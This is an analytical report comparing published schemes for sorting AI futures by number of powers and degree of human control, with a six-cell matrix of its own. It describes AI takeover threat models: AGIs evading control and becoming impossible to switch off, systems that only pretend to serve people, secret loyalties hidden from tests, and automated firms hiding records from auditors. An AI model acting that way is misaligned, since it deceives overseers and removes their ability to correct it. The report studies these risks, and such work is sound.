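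The grid includes the Autocracy but not the League, where power isn't concentrated. It also omits a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none is human. An AI takeover or gradual disempowerment could end in either concentration or a power shift, and it is unclear how likely each outcome is. This is one reason to be wary of treating all AI risk as power concentration. The other is that such a broad category hides differences that matter for prevention, since stopping a general from seizing power takes different safeguards from stopping a slow drift.

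### Counting developers

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses two axes: how centralised AGI development is, and how AGI affects the balance of power between countries. It uses centralisation because government planners usually want to start from something that policy can change. Export controls on chips, for example, affect how many organisations can afford to build AGI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues revised their scenarios after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and arrived at eight.

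| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race to build AGI | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

They selected these futures for their impact, without claiming that they are the likeliest or cover every possibility.

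Humans clearly lose control in only one of the eight scenarios, the AGI Coup. Companies and armed forces hurry to use AGIs that their makers haven't made safe. The AGIs evade control, cooperate with one another and become so essential that nobody can switch them off. A coalition of AGIs then becomes the dominant actor in world politics.

The Wild Frontier is in the same column, but in this scenario AGI is cheap and spreads everywhere, and states struggle against companies, criminals and political radicals that use it. The United States and its adversaries lose power in both scenarios, but in the Wild Frontier much of it goes to other humans. Scenarios in the same column can therefore differ in how much control humanity has.

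Pavel and colleagues mention another way to lose control, in which people voluntarily hand authority to AGIs because that makes society more efficient. This could happen without the AGIs cooperating with one another. It resembles the Hollow League but has no scenario of its own. Pavel and colleagues say it is highly speculative that misaligned AGIs might exploit such a handover.

The other columns are about national power, which can grow while citizens lose their say. In the New '90s, the American government directly controls the development of AGI, and the United States decides who else benefits. This scenario could come to resemble the Republic if voters kept control of that government, or the Autocracy if one official controlled it. Pavel and colleagues treat citizens' wellbeing and whether AGI favours authoritarian governments as secondary variables within the scenarios.

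Centralised development also differs from a small number of powers at the end, because the rows describe the race to AGI, and the number of contestants in the race can differ from the number of powers afterwards. In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies pull well ahead. The AGI Coup is in the row for a single leading actor, although a few companies build the systems.

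In *Advanced AI*, a study from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. They warn that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. The web edition, *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings, making ten in all.

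The two endings of a scenario share its position on the axes, so the differences between them show what the axes do not determine. In Arms race, the United States and China compete to build military AI. One ending is a war in which largely automated command systems launch strikes within seconds, with very little human oversight. In the other, the two countries negotiate a fragile truce, neutral auditors watch the main data centres, and the European Union becomes a third bloc. Rival powers remain in both endings, but human leaders have far more say over events in the truce.

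In the scenario Take-off, AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating pace. The result is either material abundance under machine governance or a world where AI systems have only pretended to serve humanity. The two outcomes differ mainly in the systems' goals. Neither the speed of progress nor the concentration of development determines whether people under machine governance could change their minds and take back control.

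The Centre for Future Generations chose its variables by a method that gives a reason not to use human control as an axis. The team started with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered important for policy and as causally independent of one another as possible. One is whether a developer has a lead of at least a year, and another is whether anyone knows how to make AI systems share their developer's goals even when humans can no longer check the work. The nine yes-or-no parameters allow $2^9 = 512$ combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race without automated AI research, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

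Collective human control is not one of the nine starting variables. The team dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are, and human control also looks like a consequence of other things. A planner who needs to know which policies to change has good reason to leave out such consequences.

But this reasoning counts equally against using the number of powers as an axis. The team also dropped decisive strategic advantage because they considered it a consequence, and Bostrom's account of how a singleton arises depends on that lead. If the purpose is to describe where the world could end up, both axes have to be consequences.

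### Sorting by how things turn out

*Ranking the endgames of AI development* (Herrington, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a tree of yes-or-no questions to sort possible worlds 100 to 200 years or more from now. Herrington ranks twelve endgames by his own preferences, which he describes as largely utilitarian.

The tree includes both human control and the number of powers. One branch contains worlds where AI controls the planet's resources and humans cannot regain them. Another contains worlds where at most ten companies have practically all the influence over how people use superintelligent AI. It includes worlds with one such company and worlds with ten fierce rivals, though only the single company might be able to overrule everyone else.

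The branch of Herrington's tree that comes closest to collective human agency sets apart worlds where AI serves only the part of society that built it, possibly with some government intervention, and everyone else has little or no control. Herrington ranks one such world fifth. In his top-ranked world, a few firms still run the AI, but society as a whole decides what values it follows. The tree therefore separates the Autocracy from the Republic.

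The Republic and the League, however, fall into the same category, because in both at most ten companies run the AI and society sets the AI's values. Herrington distinguishes his endgames after an AI takeover by how people fare, not by the number of AI systems in charge. They range from rule that leaves humans better off, through tyranny, to extinction and lives that people would rather not live. He expects so much misinformation in some of these worlds that the people in them might find it very hard to tell which one they were in.

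The Hollow League has no obvious place in the tree, because no AI system has taken over and neither the companies that built the AI nor society controls the result. Herrington accepts that many worlds will be ambiguous when every question has only two answers.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive chart from 2026, shows human control on a continuous scale. The horizontal axis is how much control humans keep, and the vertical axis is how well they fare. The chart contains 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist, and users can add eight routes to an AI takeover, for a total of 34 futures.

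This chart separates control from comfort, which the other schemes mostly don't. A rich population whose votes change nothing would be high on the chart but far to the left, while a poorer one that governed itself would be lower and further to the right. The chart has no axis for the number of powers, so the Republic and the League would be in the same place if their people were equally well off. The Autocracy is harder to place, because "how much control humans retain" could refer to humanity at large or to any human at all.

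Globaia observes that most of its futures involve surrendering control. This describes the collection rather than the odds, since adding ten stories about successful treaties could change the majority. Globaia also finds that the bad futures are the ones that cannot be reversed. The number of powers might matter here, if Bostrom is right that a bad singleton could last indefinitely. The chart would show a bad world with one ruler at the same point as a bad world with several, even if people had a much better chance of escaping the second.

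### The seven schemes compared

The table's last column lists which of the four invented worlds each scheme would group together. The groupings for the two think-tank studies are based on the assumption that AI progress was equally fast in each world and that the same countries led it.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Number of futures | Role of human control | Invented worlds it groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
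| Mowshowitz | Who controls the AGIs or the future; one, a few or many | 11 situations once AGI exists | An axis, on which control by any human counts | Republic with Autocracy; League with Hollow League |
| Takeover variables | Speed; one AI system or many; their goals | 7 stories | An assumption that humans have lost it | None; only the Hollow League could qualify |
| Power-concentration grid | Human or AI holders; sought or unsought | 4 cells | An axis, but only for concentrated power | None; only the Autocracy clearly fits |
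| Pavel and colleagues (2025) | Centralisation of development; balance of power between countries | 8 scenarios | A result | Republic with Autocracy; League with Hollow League |
| Özcan and colleagues (2025) | Speed of progress; concentration of development | 5 scenarios, 10 endings | A result | Republic with Autocracy; League with Hollow League |
| Herrington (2025) | A tree of yes-or-no questions | 12 endgames | Branches of the tree | Republic with League |
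| Globaia (2026) | Human control; wellbeing | 26, plus 8 takeover routes | An axis | Republic with League, if equally well off |

Mowshowitz and the two think-tank studies group together worlds that have the same number of powers, while Herrington and Globaia group together worlds where people have similar control. Classifying worlds by both the number of powers and collective human control separates all four combinations.

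The composite scheme combines human control with the number of powers in a matrix of six cells. Mowshowitz had already combined a count with levels of control, but his levels need two changes. They have to show whether people at large share the control, as Herrington's branch for AI that serves only its creators does. They also have to measure control over what happens in society, because control over the AI systems alone doesn't distinguish the League from the Hollow League. The levels adapted from Kulveit and colleagues make the second change.

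A matrix of this kind is less useful for choosing policies, because both of its axes describe results. It does not cover chip exports, safety research or treaties, so a government that wanted to move from the Hollow League towards the League would need variables like those of Pavel and colleagues or the Centre for Future Generations to work out what it could do.

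## The combined matrix, cell by cell

The six-cell matrix below is original to this report. A world belongs in the top row if one actor can overrule every other actor, and in the bottom row if no actor can. The columns depend on who, if anyone, steers the economy, culture and the state. Counting powers alone would give only the labels in the table's first column.

| | Broad human control | Control by a few humans | No effective human control |
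|---|---|---|---|
| One power ("singleton" or "unipolar") | A democratic world authority. Danger: a bad decision or a seizure of power that nobody can escape by leaving | A ruling group whose AI systems can overrule everyone else. Danger: a tyranny that outlives the tyrants | An AI system that governs everyone, kindly or cruelly. Danger: goals that nobody can correct |
| Several powers ("multipolar") | Self-governing societies that coexist. Danger: races and wars that none of them wants | Rival states or firms with a few people in charge of each. Danger: rulers who fight one another and answer to nobody at home | Automated firms that trade with one another. Danger: competition that leaves no room for human needs |

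Collective human agency is high in the left column and low in the other two. This is because too few humans share power in the middle column, and humans hold too little power in the right column. Relative and absolute disempowerment describe how much people have lost within either of the low columns, since people ruled by a dictator or an AI system may live in comfort or go hungry.

### Broad human control

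In a democratic world authority, people everywhere elect a body that commands the most powerful AI systems, and they can vote it out. Regions may keep their own laws and taxes, as long as the elected body can overrule them. Bostrom's democratic world republic would be an example.

Some futures that sound multipolar may belong in the same cell. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rough cluster of hopeful liberal pluralist futures, in which people and groups pursue their own ideas of a good life and nobody may impose theirs on anyone else. The main safeguard is the right to leave. But a powerful group might trap its members, so some mechanism must be able to override every group, and nobody can have a right to leave that mechanism. Bostrom counts a strong set of global norms as a singleton if it includes effective provisions for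 its own enforcement. An enforcement mechanism that worked everywhere would qualify, even if a thousand very different societies lived under it. The world would be in the left column only if people at large governed the mechanism.

Classical liberalism assigns enforcement to the state, and people who dislike their state can sometimes move to another, which they could not do under a world authority. According to the post, people already dispute where preventing domination ends and imposing values begins, for instance over religious education and family practices. If a world authority got this wrong, the mistake would affect everyone, and if officials captured the authority, there would be no neighbouring states to threaten them.

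The closest published scenario to several powers with broad human control is the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, one of two futures in the non-profit Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviews with contributors such as Vitalik Buterin of the Ethereum blockchain project. In the d/acc pathway, progress in science, government and infrastructure comes from technologies that help people coordinate. Initiative is bottom-up, and developers prioritise defensive technology. The scenarios run to 2035, and the Foresight Institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

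The placement depends on two of the three adjectives. "Decentralised" suggests the bottom row and "democratic" the left column. Without democracy, decentralised, defensive technology could just as well produce a hundred fortified estates whose residents could not remove the owner.

The project's other scenario, the Tool AI pathway, relies on powerful systems with limited agency that assist people. The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a podcast interview, describes it as prioritizing human oversight and democratic control. Without democratic control, such tools would keep a world out of the right column but not the middle one, because a tool serves whoever owns it. They would not determine the row either, since one government or fifty could own them.

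Several self-governing societies need some reason not to attack one another. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a cluster of writings in which changed incentives provide that reason. If AI makes the world's economy many times larger, a society gains little from a bigger share of it but could lose everything in a war. AI negotiators can also make agreements easier to find and check. The peace then lasts if defending territory takes fewer resources than seizing it.

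The post acknowledges gaps in its argument. It assumes that people care more about how much they have than about having more than others, but status stays scarce however rich everyone gets. If two groups claim the same holy site, a lottery could settle the matter, but somebody would have to make the loser accept the result. Countries may also race for advantage before the abundance arrives.

War could also start by accident, as in the "flash war" Andrew Critch describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically when they detect an attack. In another, people read the systems' reports and have public instructions to retaliate if one shows an attack. Either way, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. People make the final decision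 in the second version, but they have already committed to it. Both countries could be democracies whose voters approved the policy, so the danger belongs in the left column as much as in the others.

### Control by a few humans

Seizing a country has usually required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse to fire and officials who could delay. If AI systems did their jobs, a small group might need almost nobody's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson has pointed out that such a coup closely resembles an AI takeover, because in both cases superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the few people who control it.

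80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from an organisation that gives career advice, describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI systems for a coup:

- Developers may train the systems to obey a particular official instead of the law.
- Someone may give the systems a secret loyalty. They would behave normally in tests while serving that person, and they could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
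- A company or country with a big lead in hacking may break into many systems at once.

Armed forces have good reasons to test for all this, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But rivalry might make governments rush, and a sophisticated secret loyalty could be very hard to find. A coup may also need only a small force, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

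A coup puts the world in the top row only if the new rulers can overrule every other country, or eventually gain the means to. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. If a general took over a medium-sized state, the world would still have several powers, one of them now ruled by a dictator.

A few people could also get there without a coup. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI matches human scientists at AI research, and its rivals, some in China, are only months behind. The government puts all American AI development under a secret nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue.

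The president then proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, Paradox. The council's economic models run on Apex technology and subtly favour the company. They predict collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the nation, but most of those advisers come from Apex or Paradox. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated. The executives could take over the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way.

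By the end, this world has one power, and a few people control it, although the president and the council are still in office. The story is deliberately stylised, and it depends on no outsider being able to detect the bias in Apex's systems. Independent auditors or a good rival model might prevent this outcome.

The obvious danger is tyranny. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A ruler with an automated economy and army would be harder to remove than past tyrants, because strikes and uprisings lose their force when the ruler needs neither workers nor soldiers. AI systems could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, and if there is only one power, no foreign enemy can bring the regime down.

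80,000 Hours also gives reasons why life under such a regime might be tolerable, though it does not find them particularly convincing. The economy might be so productive that a ruler could make everyone rich at little cost. Rulers repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to repress them. The people who end up in charge might be decent, for instance if they took power reluctantly to stop a reckless race. But people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and even good intentions may not survive decades without any check.

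The Centre for Future Generations includes corporate power consolidation and geopolitical competition among its pathways, and either could lead to a world of rival firms or states, each controlled by a handful of people. Unlike people under a single autocrat, their subjects would have some hope that a foreign power might topple the regime or take them in. But an insecure ruler still has a motive to silence critics and torture dissidents, and a ruler whose factories run themselves has little economic reason to attract other countries' emigrants. So it is unclear whether ordinary people would be safer under several autocrats than under one.

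Rivalry endangers everyone else as well. A sole developer of AI would have no competitor to beat and so less reason to skimp on safety, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. A single power would also remove the risk of war between great powers and could limit access to AI that helps design biological weapons. With several autocrats, all these risks would remain, and the public would have no say in how much risk to run. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, treaties and technical progress could also reduce these risks, so nobody has to choose between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe.

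### No effective human control

A single AI system that governs everyone could be hostile and treat people as obstacles, or it could be a guardian that tries to give people what they want. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* includes a cluster of guardian proposals called preference extrapolation, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then brings it about. In one version, the AI looks for wishes that humanity has in common. In another, it extrapolates each person's wishes separately and settles conflicts by compromise or bargaining.

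Each version depends on two difficult assumptions, that the AI can read people's preferences without distorting them and that somebody can trust the process not to add values of its own. The common version also requires that humanity's wishes agree well enough to act on. If any of this went wrong, people might notice and still be unable to stop it. That is the main danger of this cell, even when the AI is benevolent. For a while, people might also be unable to tell a real guardian from systems that only pretended to serve them, as in one ending of the Take-off scenario.

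The post's "cosmic bargain" is harder to place. Humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and leaves the rest to its AI successors, in return for survival and a good life within its share. People might govern their own part democratically. But if the successors could take it back whenever they liked, people would hold it only with their permission. The bargain gives humans real control only if something deters the AI systems from breaking it.

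When there are several powers, humans can be excluded without anyone deciding to exclude them. Critch's production web begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software becomes so good that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade with one another and with new manufacturers that can build almost anything. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace most human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

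People then enjoy an abundance of very cheap goods. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the records they would have used to see what the companies were doing. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts are little help because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, their sites are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up the resources that people need to survive, as in Critch's flash economy.

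In one of Critch's retellings of the story, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments do demand reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. If competition to produce works in the same way, shutting down one dangerous company would not help much, because another would take its place.

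Scott Alexander described a simpler case in his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016). One company turns steel into mining robots and sells them for money or cheap steel. Another uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money or cheap robots. The two could trade with each other indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody else wanted either. Alexander adds that the real economy is vastly more complicated, so the example shows only that such a loop is conceivable.

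Paul Christiano disputed the production web scenario, arguing that a firm loyal to its shareholders could also automate fully, produce as efficiently as any other, and then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders wanted. In his view, competition explains why firms invest so much, but not what they do with the wealth. Critch replied that firms that aim only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those with some further purpose, such as people having good relationships with their children.

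The disagreement is partly about how much loyalty makes a firm less competitive. A loyal firm is at no disadvantage if it can reinvest as fast as its rivals and pay its shareholders later, but it falls behind if it has to leave farmland unused or keep the air breathable and its rivals do not. Even if Christiano is right, the result depends on who owns the shares. Firms loyal to a thousand billionaires would put the world in the middle column. Only very broad ownership, or a public able to tax and regulate the firms, would put it in the left one.

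Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", from *Superintelligence*, is a technologically advanced society that contains intricate and highly intelligent structures but no conscious being, and nobody whose welfare matters morally. It would have economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit". In the production web humans die out, but Critch leaves open whether the machines feel anything. If they do, the world after humans might contain a great deal of happiness or suffering, whereas the Disneyland contains neither. Neither axis of the matrix depends on consciousness. The Disneyland fits the cell for competing machines because competition could favour unconscious machines if they were cheaper, but a single AI system might also build such a world.

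### What "multipolar" and "singleton" cover

Bostrom meant "singleton" to cover both a world federation and a tyranny. "Multipolar" is just as broad, since it covers both a world of self-governing societies and an economy that runs without people.

This affects arguments about which kind of world to prefer. Avoiding rule by a single tyrant is a sound reason to favour a multipolar world, but it doesn't ensure that people have control. People in the production web have none, even though no tyrant rules them. A singleton could stop an arms race, but the argument for preferring one on that basis needs a further premise about who controls it, since it could answer to every adult on Earth or to three executives.

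The matrix describes a future by how many powers there are and who controls them. The number of powers gives some indication of danger, as Bostrom's comparison of a ruinous state with a bad singleton showed. Critch accepts that a singleton could cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, but he thinks this is more likely with several powers, because competition favours whichever company produces fastest.

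### What a cell leaves open

A world's position in the matrix does not determine how good it is. The benevolent guardian and the hostile machine are in the same cell, because people can't overrule either of them. To someone deciding whether to build such a system, whether people end up happy or extinct matters more than this shared lack of control.

The left column has its own range of outcomes. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment, from the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent, and the future would then be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe adds 20 percentage points of probability,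 so it gains

$$0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising the quality of the surviving futures to 100 per cent gains

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.72$$

which is 36 times as much. The result follows from the two estimates, and a reader who expects futures without catastrophe to be nearly ideal will get a very different ratio. MacAskill also concedes that improving those futures may be harder than preventing catastrophe. If his estimates are roughly right, though, people could keep control of their future and still miss most of what it could have been.

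People in control can also do terrible things. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Its concern there is a small ruling group, but large majorities have blind spots too. Suppose every adult on Earth had an equal vote, and together they decided to keep billions of conscious AI systems in misery because it was convenient. Collective human agency would still be very high, because the score counts only humans and leaves out the victims.

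Conversely, a good world might be in the right column. In an essay from the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse allow that society could reach a near-best future under AI systems that had found the correct moral view and wanted to act on it. That seems hard to reconcile with counting permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, unless it counts as one only because the systems in charge would usually have bad goals. MacAskill sets aside the related question of whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process.

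### Does control matter in itself?

One way to test people's views on this is to imagine a perfect guardian that gives everyone exactly the life they would have chosen after long reflection. The guardian will never change, and nobody can dismiss it. Philosophers disagree about whether its subjects have lost anything.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a liberal principle it calls anti-domination, which holds that no agent, however wise or well-meaning, has the right to impose its values on others. The principle applies even to a superintelligent system that is confident it has found the right values. On this view, the guardian wrongs people by ruling them without their permission, even if it rules well. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that some philosophical views value justice and political empowerment for their own sake. It gives a fair amount of weight to the ordinary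 intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong, but regards its more specific arguments as brittle.

Others value control for its results. People who can remove their rulers are safer from tyranny. When many people share power, more values and ways of life survive, and someone is more likely to question the prevailing morality. 80,000 Hours is unsure about the benefit to moral progress, because a small group that cared about getting morality right might reflect more than the public would, though it would draw on a narrower range of experience. If an AI system could secure safety, variety and moral progress better than voters can, someone who values control only for these results would have no reason to object to giving it control.

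The two views often give the same advice. Let $S$ be the value of self-government, $G$ the value of life under a good guardian and $B$ the value of life under a bad one. Let $v$ be whatever value control has in itself, and $p$ the probability that the guardian is good. An irrevocable handover is then worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{S + v - B}{G - B}$$

If $S$ is 60 and $G$ is 100, someone who sets $B$ at 0 and gives control no value in itself would need $p$ to be above 0.6. The threshold rises to 0.8 if they value control in itself at 20. It also rises to 0.8 if they give control no value in itself but think a bad guardian would be terrible enough to set $B$ at −100. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people can refuse the same handover equally firmly when one values control in itself and the other fears what might happen without it.

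They disagree when the risk disappears, at $p = 1$. The person who values control only for its results accepts the guardian gladly. The one who gives control a value of 20 also accepts, with some regret, and would refuse only if that value were 40 or more. A strict believer in anti-domination refuses whatever the numbers, because the principle limits what an agent may do rather than adding a benefit to weigh.

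The formula assumes that nobody can reverse the handover. If people could dismiss the guardian, they would only have delegated work to it, and the world would be in the left column. The guardian's defenders therefore have to explain why people should be unable to dismiss it. They might say that a demagogue could persuade voters to remove a guardian that was protecting them, or that voters might want to remove it so they could mistreat a minority. Both could happen, but a bad guardian could give the same reasons for staying in power, and its subjects would have no safe way to check whether they were true.

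The two sides might differ less in practice. If a guardian worked out what people would want on reflection, it might find that most of them wanted to govern themselves, with a right to leave and no ruler. To carry out their wishes, it would then have to give up its power. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* similarly observes that preference extrapolation and liberal pluralism could support much the same world, even though they differ on who has the authority to choose it.

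## How human control can fall while the number of powers stays the same

A world can move from the left column of the matrix to the right without any power overtaking another. The main argument for this comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who do not write about polarity; their argument is applied to the matrix only in the composite scheme. They hold that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, skilled and reasonably willing. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and deliberate steering weakens too.

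Suppose the members of the League, the invented world of five democracies that each command one national company's AI systems, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of all power. The squares of these shares add up to 0.225, so the effective number of powers is 1/0.225, or about 4.4. If all five states automate at the same pace, their shares, and therefore the effective number, stay the same.

### Influence through dependence

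Passengers who dislike a railway company can take the bus or vote for a party that promises to regulate the company. These are explicit controls. The company also needs drivers, engineers and clerks. They can refuse to run an unsafe train or tell a newspaper about a cover-up, and the company has to pay them enough to live on. Nobody set up this dependence to control the railway, but it limits what the managers can do.

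Explicit controls such as elections also rely on officials and workers, who can frustrate a coup or a government that ignores an election result. If machines did their jobs, the electoral law could protect voters less without any change to its wording.

The argument applies even if AI systems are obedient, but it depends on AI replacing people in nearly all work, including jobs that don't exist yet. Power looms put hand weavers out of work, but mill owners still needed mechanics and overseers, and the weavers' children found other trades. If people keep a large class of work that machines can't take over, employers and rulers will still need them, and the argument will be much weaker.

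### Wages and customers

In the United States, workers receive roughly 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is nearly 70 per cent of gross domestic product. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to explain why the economy caters to people. Firms pay wages because they need workers, the workers spend the money, and other firms compete to make what the workers want.

Automation breaks this circle because the workers whom firms replace lose the wages they spent as customers. Producers then turn to buyers with more to spend, such as automated firms that want chips, electricity and land. A builder with no ill will towards tenants might build a data centre instead of a block of flats because it earns more.

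A simple formula shows how much depends on ownership. Let $L$ be the share of all income that goes to wages, and let $f$ be the fraction of the rest, the income from capital, that reaches the population at large. People at large then receive

$$L + f(1 - L)$$

of all income. If $L$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0.25 (an invented figure), they receive 70 per cent. If wages fall to 5 per cent of income and $f$ does not change, they receive about 29 per cent. Should output grow fivefold in the meantime, they would still have twice their former income, so many of them might welcome the change. They would be disempowered only in relative terms. And if $f$ were 1, they would receive all income however far wages fell.

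### Ideas and the people who carry them

Ideas and customs spread when people copy them from one another, and Kulveit and colleagues treat this as a kind of evolution. Until recently, every copy needed a human host. Ideas that ruin their hosts tend to disappear with them, so culture could not drift very far from what keeps people alive and productive. For example, the Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. If AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an idea no longer needs healthy human hosts to spread.

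Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from 2025 that otherwise criticise much of the argument. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes in more detail how people might lose their part in culture. AI systems could make most of the stories, songs and commentary, and choose which of them reach an audience. They could also become the companions, tutors and therapists with whom people work out what they value. Sahoo considers losing influence over culture more dangerous than losing it over the economy or the state, because the loss can go unnoticed. People notice when they can't find work, but they judge a cultural change by preferences that the same change may have altered.

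That also makes the claim hard to test. Attitudes to slavery and women's suffrage changed greatly without any AI, and the people who changed their minds did not experience it as a loss. To distinguish capture from progress, an observer needs some standard besides how people feel afterwards.

Sahoo's small-scale example is Sydney, the Bing persona that some users tried to free. Users drew it out in early 2023, journalists wrote about it, and their articles became part of the text that later models could learn from. Researchers then found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. The case illustrates how culture made by machines can influence later machines. But people did much of the spreading because the persona fascinated them, so it is not an example of culture that spreads without human interest.

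Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people who still had money. He argues that even if AI systems produced everything, people would still choose what to consume. Anyone who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. In the comments on the post, Kulveit replied that Davidson was taking preferences as given, when culture largely forms them. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose poorly paid owners influence right-wing debate in the United States and reach people more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. Owning them gives people some control, but an owner who only tells a system to attract clicks has not chosen the ideas it spreads.

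Another participant in the same discussion was more hopeful about competition between ideas. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because witty writers were scarce and few of the good ones flattered the aristocracy. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. If 1 per cent of the spending on content were enough to make the case for human control as entertaining as the case against it, the audience's leanings would decide which case prevailed. This works only while those leanings are still sound and the platforms show people both sides.

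### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Rulers have usually needed their subjects to pay taxes, fight and run the administration, which gave the subjects something to bargain with. Rentier states show what can happen when rulers need less tax from their subjects. In Kuwait and Qatar, oil and gas revenue pays for generous public services, citizens owe no income tax on their wages, and they cannot vote their rulers out. Norway, the usual counterexample, had been a parliamentary democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has remained one while continuing to tax wages.

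Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive an oil windfall. But oil replaces only tax revenue, so even a very rich oil state still needs people to work as police and clerks, although Gulf monarchies fill many other jobs with foreign workers who have no vote. AI might provide the revenue and also do the work of soldiers and officials. No country has been through that, so Norway's example could understate the danger to an established democracy as easily as overstate it.

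Some writers call the extended argument the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists associate with oil. A state or company that earns its money from AI has less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. Davidson accepts that this could concentrate power among a few capital owners, executives and officials. He distinguishes it from a coup because the elite don't have to seize anything and can let markets and culture take their course while everyone else loses influence. But he sees little reason for the elite to lose their own power unless their AI systems have goals of their own.

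Kulveit questions whether even the people who hold formal power would keep real control. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they charged and could spend the proceeds, but today he has almost no influence over either. A critic in the same thread objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to them. The example is therefore weak evidence that rulers would lose power without a fight.

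If the government's AI systems obey the president personally, the result is something like a dictatorship. If they serve the institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving decisions they can no longer redirect. Davidson asks why those officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Between these two cases, the systems could follow laws that a working legislature can amend. That would keep a country in the left column, provided the legislators understood what the systems were doing without depending on those same systems to tell them.

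### How a loss in one system spreads

People often use one social system to correct another. They vote for limits on working hours, boycott firms that pollute, and read newspapers that expose ministers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's position in the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Automated firms might pay for election campaigns and get looser rules in return. AI-made media might then present the new rules as progress, which would reduce resistance to the next round of automation.

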